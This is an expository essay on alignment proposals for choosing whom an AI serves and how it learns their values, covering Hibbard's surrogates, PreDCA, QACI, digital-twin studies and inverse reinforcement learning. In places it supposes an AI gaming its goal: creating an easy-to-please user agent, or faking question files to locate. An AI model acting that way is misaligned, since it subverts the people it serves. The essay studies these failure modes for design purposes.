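An AI may be able to use an agency measure to tell that a woman is an agent and her thermostat isn't, but an accurate model of Earth contains billions of people, and the measure doesn't determine which of them the AI should serve. Hibbard has the designers list the people to serve. Kosoy has the AI work out whom to serve from each agent's role in the AI's origin.

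### A list with a channel for each name

In Hibbard's proposal, the designers compile an explicit list, D, of the humans alive when they create the second-stage agent. Each entry d refers both to a person and to the surrogate agent that talked to that person during the first stage. The list could include everyone. Hibbard later confirmed that the design would, in principle, model the preferences of billions of people, so it would need billions of surrogates.

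Pairing people with surrogates lets the second-stage agent reach each person in the model λ(h), which learned from every message they exchanged. To question the modelled Maria, the agent gives the model an action in which her surrogate asks her something, then reads her reply in the resulting observation. The agent doesn't need to know which of the model's variables represent her. Hibbard stresses this advantage because nobody knows how to explain a person's behaviour by examining the internal states of such a model.

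The list therefore avoids most of the difficulties that the bridge transform and the agency measures address. If the designers relearn the model and the new version encodes Maria differently, the same messages still reach her. Thermostats and drinks companies don't get surrogates, so the designers don't need a score to exclude them. Someone asleep when the second stage begins is still on the list.

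The design assumes that replies through a channel come from the person named on the list, but someone or something else could produce them. Suppose Maria's brother answers her phone one time in ten, and she would rate a possible future at 0.9 while he would rate it at 0.2. An accurate model predicts the mixture, so the expected rating is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the second-stage agent attributes all of it to Maria. A program that drafts her messages could distort the result much more. Hibbard's surrogates see and hear people as well as exchanging text with them, which would expose the cruder substitutions, but his formulas treat the reply as hers. The channel also doesn't show whether the model contains Maria's preferences or only general patterns of language.

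Some people can't use a channel or don't want one. For young children, Hibbard has the modelled parents or guardians answer instead. He also concedes that the design is very intrusive, and suggests a contract in which people consent to be modelled in return for having their values count. Someone who refused would have no say in what the second-stage agent does, even though it would still affect her life. In 2012 he had called it an appealing goal to let people minimise their contact with the AI while still protecting their interests, but a list that depends on surrogates doesn't achieve this.

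Whoever compiles the list also has a great deal of power. Nothing in the mathematics prevents the designers from listing only themselves. For Hibbard, the key question is whether the AI's utility function is democratic or serves only a few people.

### Agents that could have prevented the AI

PreDCA's hypotheses have no names or surrogate channels attached to them, but the AI can find its own source code in them, so Kosoy defines the candidates by their relation to that code.

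Call the AI G and some other agent H. H is a precursor of G under a hypothesis Θ if there is some policy σ such that, had H followed σ, G's code would never have run. The test has five steps:

1. Apply Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform to Θ to find the running programs, and keep those that score as agents.
2. Take one of these agents, H, and choose a policy σ that H could have followed.
3. Change Θ so that H's program gives the outputs that σ prescribes.
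4. Check whether G's code still runs under the changed hypothesis.
5. If it doesn't, H is a precursor. If it does, try another σ. H fails only if G's code runs under every σ.

The bridge transform can never prove that a program isn't running, so step 4 presumably must check whether the changed hypothesis still implies that G runs.

H qualifies if at least one policy H could have followed would have prevented G, even if H didn't build G or had never heard of it. Suppose an engineer wrote G, and a colleague would have launched it if she had stayed at home. The engineer still qualifies, because deleting the code would have prevented G. It doesn't matter whether H would ever have chosen such a policy or understood its effect. A baby qualifies if some pattern of crying would have kept the engineer away from work for good.

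Small changes to G can matter too. Renaming a variable makes no difference, because the universe would still contain the same information about G's outputs. But if G is a trained network and its training takes a random seed from the clock, a neighbour could have caused a different network to run by delaying the engineer a minute. On a strict reading, G would then never have existed, so the neighbour is a precursor. Kosoy suggests that the precursors might include every human who ever lived, and maybe some earlier hominids.

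Agents that appear after the launch fail the test. Those whose existence depends on what G does fail at step 1, because the AI is still deciding what to do and so leaves its own policy open when it applies the bridge transform. If G might or might not build a robot, Θ doesn't imply that the robot's program runs, so the robot never becomes a candidate. A child born next year for reasons unconnected with G may be a candidate, but nothing the child does can affect whether G's code runs, because the code will already have run by then.

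### When the hypothesis already includes the launch

Step 3 can fail for the person who most obviously qualifies. It discards every case in which H's program gives a different output, which works only if the hypothesis leaves the output open. Suppose a programmer can either launch G or cancel it, and Θ describes her so fully that it implies she launches. Θ then allows only one case:

launch, and G runs.

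If the agent now requires "cancel", nothing remains of Θ, and there is no universe left in which to check for G.

Kosoy hopes that such hypotheses won't matter much, since it may take many extra bits to describe a universe in which the programmer's choice is already settled. A hypothesis that leaves the launch completely open has a different problem. The agent judges its policies by the worst case, which is that G never exists. G's policy makes no difference to that case, so the agent in effect ignores the hypothesis. Under a third kind of hypothesis, the programmer launches G only if she predicts that it will behave well. The launch is then open while G's policy is open, and a good policy settles it. The test works for this kind of hypothesis, and the agent still has a reason to take it into account.

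Her proposed repair is to apply the test to coarser hypotheses as well. A coarsening of Θ allows everything that Θ allows, and more. In this example, one coarsening allows two cases:

launch, and G runs

cancel, and G doesn't run.

Requiring "cancel" now leaves the second case, so the programmer is a precursor.

The coarsening must not be much more complex to describe than Θ. Otherwise, anyone could qualify as a precursor. Suppose Θ implies that a certain stranger did not cough at noon last Tuesday. One coarsening adds the case in which he coughed and G didn't run, which would make him a precursor. But specifying the stranger, the moment and the strange effect of the cough takes extra bits, so a limit on complexity can exclude this coarsening.

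In a later version, Kosoy applies the change of policy to all the coarsenings of Θ in the simplicity prior together, then rescales the result. The stranger's cough then counts for little because its coarsening has little weight. But complete ignorance is also a coarsening, and it has a very short description. Under complete ignorance, anyone's cough might have prevented anything, so the result has to depend on how the weights compare, not just on whether a suitable coarsening exists. Kosoy has said that one of her main concerns about PreDCA is that its definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes.

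Kosoy has also sketched a definition that doesn't require choosing alternative policies. The agent applies the bridge transform once to find out which programs are running. It then treats those facts as the physical state of the universe and applies the transform again to find out whose outputs affect whether G runs. There are two natural ways to set up the second application, and she wasn't sure which was correct.

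### The nearest agent in the loop

PreDCA originally combined the utility functions of all the human precursors. Kosoy then proposed a way to single out the user, based on how quickly someone using a computer sees what it displays and can respond.

To find out who can see its outputs, the AI works out what would happen under a hypothesis if it took a random action. It then calculates the mutual information between that action, A, and another agent's observations, O:

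I(A; O) = Σ P(a, o) log₂ [P(a, o) / (P(a) P(o))],

summed over every possible action a and observation o. This is the number of bits that the observations reveal about the action. Suppose the AI displays one of 256 symbols, all equally likely. A woman at the screen can tell exactly which symbol it was, so she gets 8 bits. A man in the next room hears a beep for half of the symbols and silence for the rest, so he gets 1 bit. Someone on another continent gets none. The AI doesn't have to do anything at random in reality, because the whole calculation takes place within the hypothesis. It can also calculate the reverse, which is how much its own observations would reveal about a random action by the woman.

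Kosoy uses these calculations to construct two causal cones. The future cone starts when the AI starts and contains the points on other agents' timelines that the AI's actions can affect. The past cone ends at a later time t on the AI's timeline and contains the points that can affect what the AI has observed by then. An agent in the overlap can observe something the AI does and respond before t. If t is a few seconds after the start, the overlap might include only the person at the keyboard. After a day it might include people she has talked to, and after a year it could include much of the world. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor that enters the overlap at the smallest t.

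The two directions carry different amounts of information, because the user can see every symbol on the screen but the AI's sensors pick up only a small part of what happens in her nervous system. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value for which the designers expect only the user to be in the overlap. The AI then raises the amount of mutual information it requires and selects the agent that remains in the overlap longest. In a discussion with Soto, Kosoy described counting everyone within a threshold as a user, which would let two people share a screen.

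The precursor condition is still necessary, because otherwise the AI could create an agent and make it the user. A program on the same computer could respond within a microsecond, far faster than any person, and the AI could give it a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Hibbard fixes his list when the second-stage agent starts, partly to remove a similar incentive to create new people who are easier to please.

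### Five candidates

Imagine a small world with five agents besides G. A programmer wrote G and sits at its terminal on launch day. Her mother lives in another town and phones her every evening. A rival at the same company could have blocked the project but let it go ahead. An operator will take over the terminal three weeks after the launch, but until then he is at a polar station, and nothing he has done could have affected the others. The fifth agent is a slightly altered copy of G, which G can start a tenth of a second after the launch. The copy is altered because an exact one would count as the same program as G.

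| Agent | Could it have prevented G? | Earliest response to G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes, by deleting the code | 5 seconds | User |
| Mother | Yes, by persuading her daughter to resign | 1 day, through her daughter | Precursor only |
| Rival | Yes, by blocking the project | 2 days, through a memo to the programmer | Precursor only |
| Operator | No | 3 weeks | Neither |
| Altered copy | No, because it exists only if G creates it | 0.1 seconds | Neither |

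Without the precursor condition, the copy would be the user. Hibbard's list would exclude the copy and include all four people, if a surrogate could reach the polar station.

This is a bad result for the operator, who may work with G every day for years, yet G takes his wishes into account only if the programmer cares about them. If a hospital bought G, the patients would be in the same position. In the real world, the operator would probably be a precursor, since most people could at some point have done something to stop a launch, perhaps by making a bomb threat. He still wouldn't be the user, because the AI measures t from its own start and he arrives three weeks later.

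If the programmer is ill on launch day and the rival takes her place out of curiosity, he passes both tests and G serves him alone. The causal test finds whoever is nearest to the AI, regardless of who owns it or ought to benefit from it. The designers could allow for the programmer's absence by setting the threshold at a day, but that would also include her mother. PreDCA's original plan would serve the mother and the rival whatever happened on launch day, even if the rival had always hoped the project would fail.

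The programmer's dog may be a precursor too, if it could have chewed through an important cable. If it lies under her desk and barks whenever G beeps, it also responds to G faster than she does. A beep carries little information, so a high threshold for mutual information would exclude the dog, but PreDCA still needs a separate step to pick out the human precursors.

Even when the test picks the intended person, the result may be bad for everyone else. Hibbard warns in his book that a very powerful AI that could consider only one person's values would make that person a dictator. Whether this happened with PreDCA would depend on how much the user cared about other people.

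Finally, G never observed most of the events that the precursor test depends on. It has to infer who could have prevented it from records and other traces, which somebody might destroy or forge. An AI that models the world well enough to be dangerous could probably detect most forgeries, because real events leave many traces and a forger would have to make them all consistent. It's less clear that such an AI could recover information from traces that had been destroyed.

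### Locating a file instead of a person

PreDCA inspired Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, to propose QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals). Leake thought it was hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would find the part of the user's mind whose preferences should count. QACI instead has the AI locate two pieces of data, a large random file that it first sends to the user's computer and the answer that the user sends back at the end of the day. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. Its goal then depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

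The file is random so that it is easy to recognise. If it is a million bits long, the chance that another random string of that length matches it is 2^-1,000,000. But a hypothesis about the universe may describe only particles or fields, so the AI needs a decoder that specifies where and when the file existed and how the computer stored its bits. A decoder that contained the whole file could appear to find it in any stone, but that decoder would be at least about a million bits long. If specifying the real location takes 5,000 bits, a universal prior favours that location by a factor of about 2^995,000, and a longer file would increase this factor.

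After finding the right bits, the AI also has to replace them with a different question and work out how the user would have responded. *QACI*, an essay about this location problem, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, a "naive" mislocation, the replacement produces garbled results. For example, the AI might find the bits while they are travelling through a network, after the computer has calculated a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The user's computer would then reject the new question as damaged. A backup copy that the user never opened would be equally useless, since changing it wouldn't change the answer.

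In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges the world so that false locations get more weight than the real one. The agent might be a remote alien civilisation, or the AI itself trying to make its job easier. The essay requires QACI to work even if the AI fills almost all of the space it can ever reach with fake questions and answers, each as easy to locate as possible. This is demanding, because a single fake that took 4,980 bits to locate would have about a million times as much weight as a real file that took 5,000.

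*QACI* also calls for a causal filter. The real exchange takes place before the AI begins to pursue its goal, so a filter that rejected anything the AI's later actions had caused would have much the same effect as PreDCA's precursor condition. It would not remove fakes made by aliens the AI could not influence. Another open question is how closely a hypothesis must match our world before the AI looks for the file in it. One possibility is to require the universe to contain a copy of Wikipedia and use that copy's location to help find the file.

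An AI that locates a file doesn't have to decide whether a person begins at the retina or the cortex, and it doesn't need an agency score. But the data don't identify their author. If the rival got into the room and wrote the answer, the AI would take its goal from him, so the designers would have to check who was at the keyboard, as they would with Hibbard's channels.

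## Getting a utility function by asking the modelled human

Once the second-stage agent has a channel to each modelled person, it can ask them to rate possible futures. It shows the modelled Maria one future at a time and asks how good it is on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks for ratings rather than a description of her values because people describe their values badly. Hibbard has the agent collect ratings for far more futures than the real Maria could judge in her lifetime and build its utility function from those ratings.

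### The formula for one rating

In Hibbard's first version, the modelled person rates her own recent experience. Let z′ be one run of the model λ(h) up to some future moment, including all its internal states. The agent then gives the model an action that puts the question to Maria. The model involves chance, so the run can continue in many ways. Let z″ be a continuation in which she answers within a reasonable time, and w(z″) the number she gives. Person d's rating of z′ is

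u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′),

with both sums taken over every such continuation.

Suppose the modelled Maria answers 0.9 with probability 0.5, 0.6 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.1, she doesn't answer in time. Her answers weighted by their probabilities add up to 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. Dividing by 0.9, the probability that she answers, gives a rating of about 0.72. This treats her silence as uninformative. If she falls silent because the future appals her, 0.72 is too high, and counting silence as a 0 would give 0.65.

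Because the question and the reply go through Maria's channel, nobody has to understand how the model represents her. The agent uses the model's internal states only to calculate how probable each continuation is and to check that it fits the messages exchanged. The exact sums are beyond any computer that could exist, so Hibbard suggests sampling. If the agent ran the model 1,000 times and averaged the answers, the standard error would be at most 0.016.

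The method therefore works even if no part of the model corresponds to Maria's preferences, as long as the model predicts her replies. But the agent learns only what Maria would say, which may differ from what she wants.

### Two copies of the model

In this first version, the Maria who answers is living in the future she rates, so the agent could raise the rating by changing her. Hibbard's remedy is to have Maria as she is now rate the future. She hasn't seen it, so the agent runs two copies of the model. One stops at the present, in a state history z₀, and the other continues to z′. The agent connects them as follows:

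1. In the present copy, it asks Maria to rate a future and shows her a view of it.
2. Maria responds, perhaps by turning towards a window or asking to see the kitchen.
3. The agent treats her response as a control and selects the matching sights and sounds from the future copy.
4. It plays them to her in the present copy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until she gives a number.

The formula for the rating keeps its form, except that z″ now continues z₀ instead of z′. The interaction history doesn't settle exactly what state Maria is in at present, so the agent also averages over the possibilities:

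u_d(z′) = Σ P(z₀ | h, q) u_d(z₀, z′), where q = λ(h).

If there is a 60 per cent chance that she is rested and would rate the future at 0.8, and a 40 per cent chance that she is tired and would rate it at 0.5, the result is 0.68.

Russell's *Human Compatible* suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard prefers interactive tours, where visitors can explore things a film would not show.

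Each tour covers only a short interval at the end of z′. The agent adds up the ratings of successive moments, with a discount γ close to 1 so that distant moments still count. If somebody clears a village to make a lake, Maria may later see only the lake, so the clearance lowers her ratings only for intervals in which she looks there and can see it or its traces.

### Combining people's ratings

The simplest way to serve everyone on the designers' list is to average their ratings. Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's numbers to another's. He relies on the fixed range from 0 to 1, which he compares to the principle of one person, one vote. Averaging also reduces noise. If a million people's ratings each had an independent error of about 0.2, the average would have an error of about 0.0002. Errors that people share, such as a common prejudice, would remain.

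The fixed range doesn't give everyone equal influence. Someone who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the agent's choice. Someone who rates two futures at 0 and 1 has five times as much influence as someone who rates them at 0.4 and 0.6, even if both care equally and differ only in how freely they use the scale.

Hibbard also considers an alternative based on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that economic inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. The corresponding formula, maximin, replaces the average with the lowest rating. Hibbard objects that the agent would then help only the least contented person, which no democracy does. One inconsolable person who rated everything at 0 would also make all futures equally good. If a dead person counted as 0, nothing the agent did could raise the minimum, but if the dead were left out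 of the calculation, the agent could raise it by letting the unhappiest person die.

His compromise applies a function f to each rating before averaging:

u(z′) = Σ_d f(u_d(z′)) / |D|,

where |D| is the number of people on the list. The function rises all the way from 0 to 1 but becomes steadily less steep, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. One function that meets his conditions is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2. Suppose a town can build a factory, which would give Maria a good job and cover Tom's house in smoke, or a park, which both would like moderately. The third row of the table adds filters to the factory's chimneys.

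| Plan | Maria | Tom | Average | Lowest | Average after f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.613 |
| Park | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Factory with filters | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.759 |

The plain factory ranks above the park under the ordinary average, but below it under f. Adding filters puts the factory above the park under f, but maximin still ranks the park first because it gives Tom 0.05 more.

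This f gives minorities only limited protection. If a plan raises nine people from 0.6 to 0.7 and drops a tenth person from 0.7 to 0.1, the total after applying f still rises by about 0.1, so the agent goes ahead. A more sharply curved function would prevent this, but the theory doesn't determine how sharp the curve should be. In 2019 Hibbard called f "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

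The function also makes the agent more cautious than the people it serves. Suppose Maria is the only person on the list, and one plan gives equal chances of a future she rates at 1 and a future she rates at 0. Another plan guarantees a future she rates at 0.46. If her ratings are true utilities, the gamble is worth 0.5 to her and she would take it. The agent refuses the gamble because it applies f to each outcome before averaging over the probabilities, which gives the gamble a value of 0.5 and the certain outcome a value of 0.584.

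### What a tour leaves out

Hibbard lists the difference between touring a future and living in it among the weaknesses of his method, but he expects people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. He argues that every sane person would rate human extinction close to 0, and that the agent will therefore never cause it as a side effect.

That depends on what the tour includes. In a world without people, Maria might find herself on an empty beach on a fine morning. She would rate that world near 0 only if she learned that everyone was dead. The acting agent supplies the software that turns the future copy into pictures and sounds, and Hibbard's formulas don't specify what that software must show.

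*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review of patients' wishes about end-of-life care, which offers some evidence on how well people judge a condition before they are in it. Most patients kept the same preferences as their health changed, but about 30 per cent changed them unpredictably. Illness is also more familiar to Maria than a 300-year life, since she has known people who were ill but never anyone who had lived that long.

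Her ratings will also depend on how the agent asks. Recent experiences influence people's judgments, and quick reactions can differ from considered ones. Averaging over Maria's possible present states evens out her moods, but whoever designs the tour still has to choose how to word the question and whether she sees the hospital or the school first. If she gives 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the result depends on the designer's choice.

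The ratings will look consistent even if Maria's preferences aren't. If she compared futures directly, she might prefer a village to a city, the city to a farm and the farm to the village. Hibbard concedes that human values don't meet the conditions for a utility function, but his procedure produces one anyway, because numerical ratings always put the futures in a definite order. Each rating also comes from a fresh copy of Maria that has seen no other future. A copy that tours a world without cancer might give it 0.95, which leaves little room for another copy to give a higher rating to a world without cancer or war. Showing every copy the same few reference futures first would help, but somebody would have to choose them.

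If the model predicts Maria by simulating her in detail, the simulation might have experiences that matter morally. Rating a million futures would then create a million short-lived simulations of her, some of them touring famines. The simulated futures are more troubling, because they contain the starving people, and the agent has to examine terrible futures to avoid them. A cruder model might predict the same answers without simulating anyone's mind. Hibbard suggests smaller models to save computation, such as one that covers only the agent's conversation with a single person, but Maria can't tour a future unless it is modelled in enough detail to explore.

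### Asking for a longer answer

Maria's rating reflects what she thinks after a short tour. Other designs give the modelled person much longer to think and ask her for an entire utility function. Christiano (2012) worked out an early version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would find it, instead of stating the goal directly.

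*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes how designers would specify a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function is whatever that brain comes up with. This defines the function precisely even though nobody can calculate it, just as one can define the number of primes below 2^(2^100) without being able to count them. The AI has to estimate the result as well as it can. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

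Leake's QACI builds a long deliberation out of the single real day between the random file and the user's answer. The AI can work out how the user would have answered if the file had asked for a utility function representing human values. Her answer becomes the next file, with a request to improve it, and the chain continues until an answer begins with an agreed marker and gives the finished function as program code, so the AI never has to interpret an English sentence. The user could also ask for branches, such as fifty chains that start from different hints and one more that compares their results.

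A chain of 1,000 days contains almost three years of work, but each day's user knows only what she can read in the file about the earlier days. If each day has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious error that nobody later catches, the whole chain has only a 37 per cent chance of being free of such errors. Christiano's version avoids these breaks in memory, but it requires predicting how a mind would develop over centuries in surroundings that no human has experienced.

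Long deliberation also creates a new opportunity for manipulation. A person with centuries to think and powerful computers might simulate the AI that is waiting for her answer. The simulated AI's behaviour could then influence her answer, and therefore the goal that the real AI is supposed to take from her. Hibbard's short tours leave little time for this, but they give the agent only Maria's first impressions to work with.

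### How well models predict a particular person

All these designs need a model that can answer as one particular person would. Hibbard compares it to long-married couples and friends, who can finish each other's sentences. But *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that people who have to choose treatment for a loved one who can no longer decide often predict inaccurately what the patient would want.

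Researchers have tested a similar task with "digital twins", language models that are given a large amount of information about a real person and answer questions in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from politics to luxury goods. The twins' accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts such as age, income and party, and 0.629 for random answers.

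The detailed information helped the model tell people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between human and twin answers was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model had only demographic facts. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results in a version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. Given both the interviews and the surveys, the model matched 72.8 per cent of a person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Using only demographic facts gave 60.4 per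 cent, and always choosing the most common answer gave 59.3 per cent. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The interviews and surveys therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves.

Researchers often report such results as a share of that consistency, which can make them look more tailored to the individual than they are. On that scale, 72.8 per cent becomes 92 per cent, but always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error because they stayed close to typical answers in the population.

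Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how closely the questions matched what the model already knew. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interviews, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material on a wider range of subjects. A second-stage agent's questions would be much further from what the model knew, since they would be about futures unlike anything Maria has discussed.

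Marchegiani (2026) makes the objection about models that predict patients' wishes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, doctors can read it directly. If they don't, the model produces a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The first point has little force against Hibbard's agent, which must rate far more futures than anyone could look up, but the second applies fully. de Font-Reaulx (2025) offers a reply in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, arguing that people's values have a rational structure, so a learner can infer some of them from others. If Maria wants clean rivers because her children swim in them, a model that has learned her reason can predict her view of a lake she has never mentioned.

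Even good average accuracy might not be enough for an agent that searches for the highest rating. Suppose Maria would really rate each of a million futures at 0.5, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction would then be about 0.74, and the agent would choose that future entirely because of the model's error. The twin studies don't test for this, because nobody in them uses the predictions to search for a high-scoring answer. They also compare answers to questionnaires and short tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' work therefore leaves open how well a simulation would resemble someone in conversation or over a long period. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that existing tests don't establish how far the twins could replace questioning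 real people.

Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict these decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from guessing the group's average in each game. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

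## Getting a utility function by inference from behaviour

Asking Maria to rate futures shows what she would say, but in Park and colleagues' money games, interviews didn't help predict what people did. The alternative is to infer her goals from how she acts, as PreDCA and the 2022 proposal by Gillen and co-authors both do.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people are noisily rational and choose each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is its value to them. If Maria orders tea on 73 per cent of her visits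 to a café and coffee on the rest, then under this assumption tea is worth ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 unit more to her than coffee. Engineers often use such methods to teach a machine a task, in which case the inferred reward only has to produce the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the aim is to learn what a person wants, the inferred preferences have to be her real ones.

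### Weighing simplicity against competence

After PreDCA has found the user's program G, it gives each candidate utility function U a probability proportional to

2^-K(U) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)], with π drawn from ξ.

Here ξ is again the baseline distribution of random policies. The expression equals 2^(g − K(U)), so the net score that PreDCA uses to recognise her as an agent also determines which goals it attributes to her.

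*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al.) uses the same rule and justifies it with Bayes' theorem, assuming that people are probably good at getting what they want. It doesn't assume that anyone has an explicit utility function in their head.

Maria's weekly shopping can show how the rule works. She mostly buys healthy food and keeps to her budget, but she often picks up chocolate at the till. The health goal is to feed her family well and cheaply. The chocolate goal adds a clause about eating chocolate whenever a shop displays it at the till. The copying goal is to do exactly what Maria does. Real goals would take far more bits than these:

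| Candidate | K(U) | Chance that a random policy does as well | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health goal | 20 bits | 2^-45 | 2^25 | 97% |
| Chocolate goal | 32 bits | 2^-52 | 2^20 | 3% |
| Copying goal | 300 bits | 2^-300 | 1 | 1 in 35 million |

The chocolate goal fits Maria's behaviour better because her lapses count as successes under it. But the extra clause makes the goal 12 bits more complex and improves the fit by only 7 bits, so the health goal is 32 times as probable. Gillen and co-authors expect the rule to generally explain irrational behaviour by limited competence rather than by odd exceptions in what people want.

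But if the chocolate clause took only 4 bits, the chocolate goal would be eight times as probable as the health goal. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern take few bits to describe, so the rule is liable to treat a person's most regular weaknesses as things she values. Soto has a similar worry about PreDCA. He thinks human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable framework to separate from values, and that the consequences could be awful if an AI adopted the quirks of a whole civilisation.

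Gillen and co-authors doubt that one bit of simplicity should count for exactly as much as one bit of competence, and they suggest finding the best exchange rate by experiment on simpler agents. There may be little room to adjust it. If the weight is written as 2^(βg − K(U)), β = 1 gives the original rule. In Maria's case, raising β to 1.1 makes the copying goal score higher than the health goal, at 30 bits to 29.5. If β is below about 0.42, a one-bit goal that rates every outcome the same scores highest.

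Gillen and co-authors also consider a likelihood that falls again at very high levels of competence, since people aren't perfect agents. This would count against the copying goal, under which Maria scores 300 bits. But the designers would then need to know how good people are at getting what they really want before finding out what that is. So far, they have implemented the rule only for a toy case with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments.

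### Situations that never arose

An observer in the café sees only what Maria orders. If the coffee machine has been broken for years, the observer could watch her order a thousand cups of tea without learning whether she prefers tea to coffee. A full model of Maria can predict what she would order if the machine worked. That prediction can also use everything the system has learned about other people, psychology, neuroscience and moral philosophy.

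Predictions like this help to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. "Have as much money as possible" might take 6 bits to describe. If g is calculated only from ordinary weeks, Maria's job and careful shopping might give this goal a g of 35 bits. Its weight would then be 2^29, 16 times that of the health goal. The model can also predict what she would do if she won a lottery, or if somebody offered to buy her children's medicine for twice what she paid. She would turn down a lot of money in these situations. If including them in the calculation cut g to 15 bits, the weight would fall to 2^9.

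The score g averages over possible worlds, weighting each by how probable the AI takes it to be. Gillen and co-authors are unsure which probabilities to use. With the AI's current beliefs, lottery wins hardly matter, and a person about to die is hard to judge because all her hypothetical futures start just before her death. With a simplicity prior over environments, most of the weight goes to extremely simple worlds, so agents score higher if they do well in places nothing like Earth.

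PreDCA's predictions also depend on which program it attributes to Maria. Many programs fit everything she has done so far, and PreDCA chooses the one with the highest net agency score. If nobody has ever offered her a bribe, her behaviour fits both a program that would take one and a program that would refuse. PreDCA would choose whichever makes her more effective at pursuing some simple goal, so her predicted answer is not independent evidence about her values.

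### Separating the goal from the planner

Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour would not be enough to infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the learner has complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, including what she would do in states she never reaches. They split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

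Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that produces the observed policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. If Maria buys chocolate at the till, she may want health and have a planner that fails at tills, or she may want chocolate and have a planner that works perfectly. Watching her for longer can't show which explanation is correct, since the learner already predicts everything she does.

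The usual remedy when too many explanations fit is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- an indifferent planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a fully rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever Maria does and 0 for anything else
- a fully anti-rational planner that always picks the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Maria does and 0 for anything else.

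If π takes 300 bits to describe, no pair can be much shorter, because anyone who has a pair can calculate π from it. Each absurd pair needs only π and a brief instruction, perhaps 310 bits in all. A sensible pair must also record which of Maria's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. If this brings the total to 340 bits, a simplicity prior makes each absurd pair about a billion times as probable as the sensible one.

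We can also reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes Maria's values from their exact opposite.

The proof that the absurd pairs are simple assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how people judge rationality. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of such a bias in every case. People from different cultures also explain the same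 behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change how someone assesses her own values. The extra 30 bits therefore depend partly on who is judging Maria, so a description of Maria alone does not contain them.

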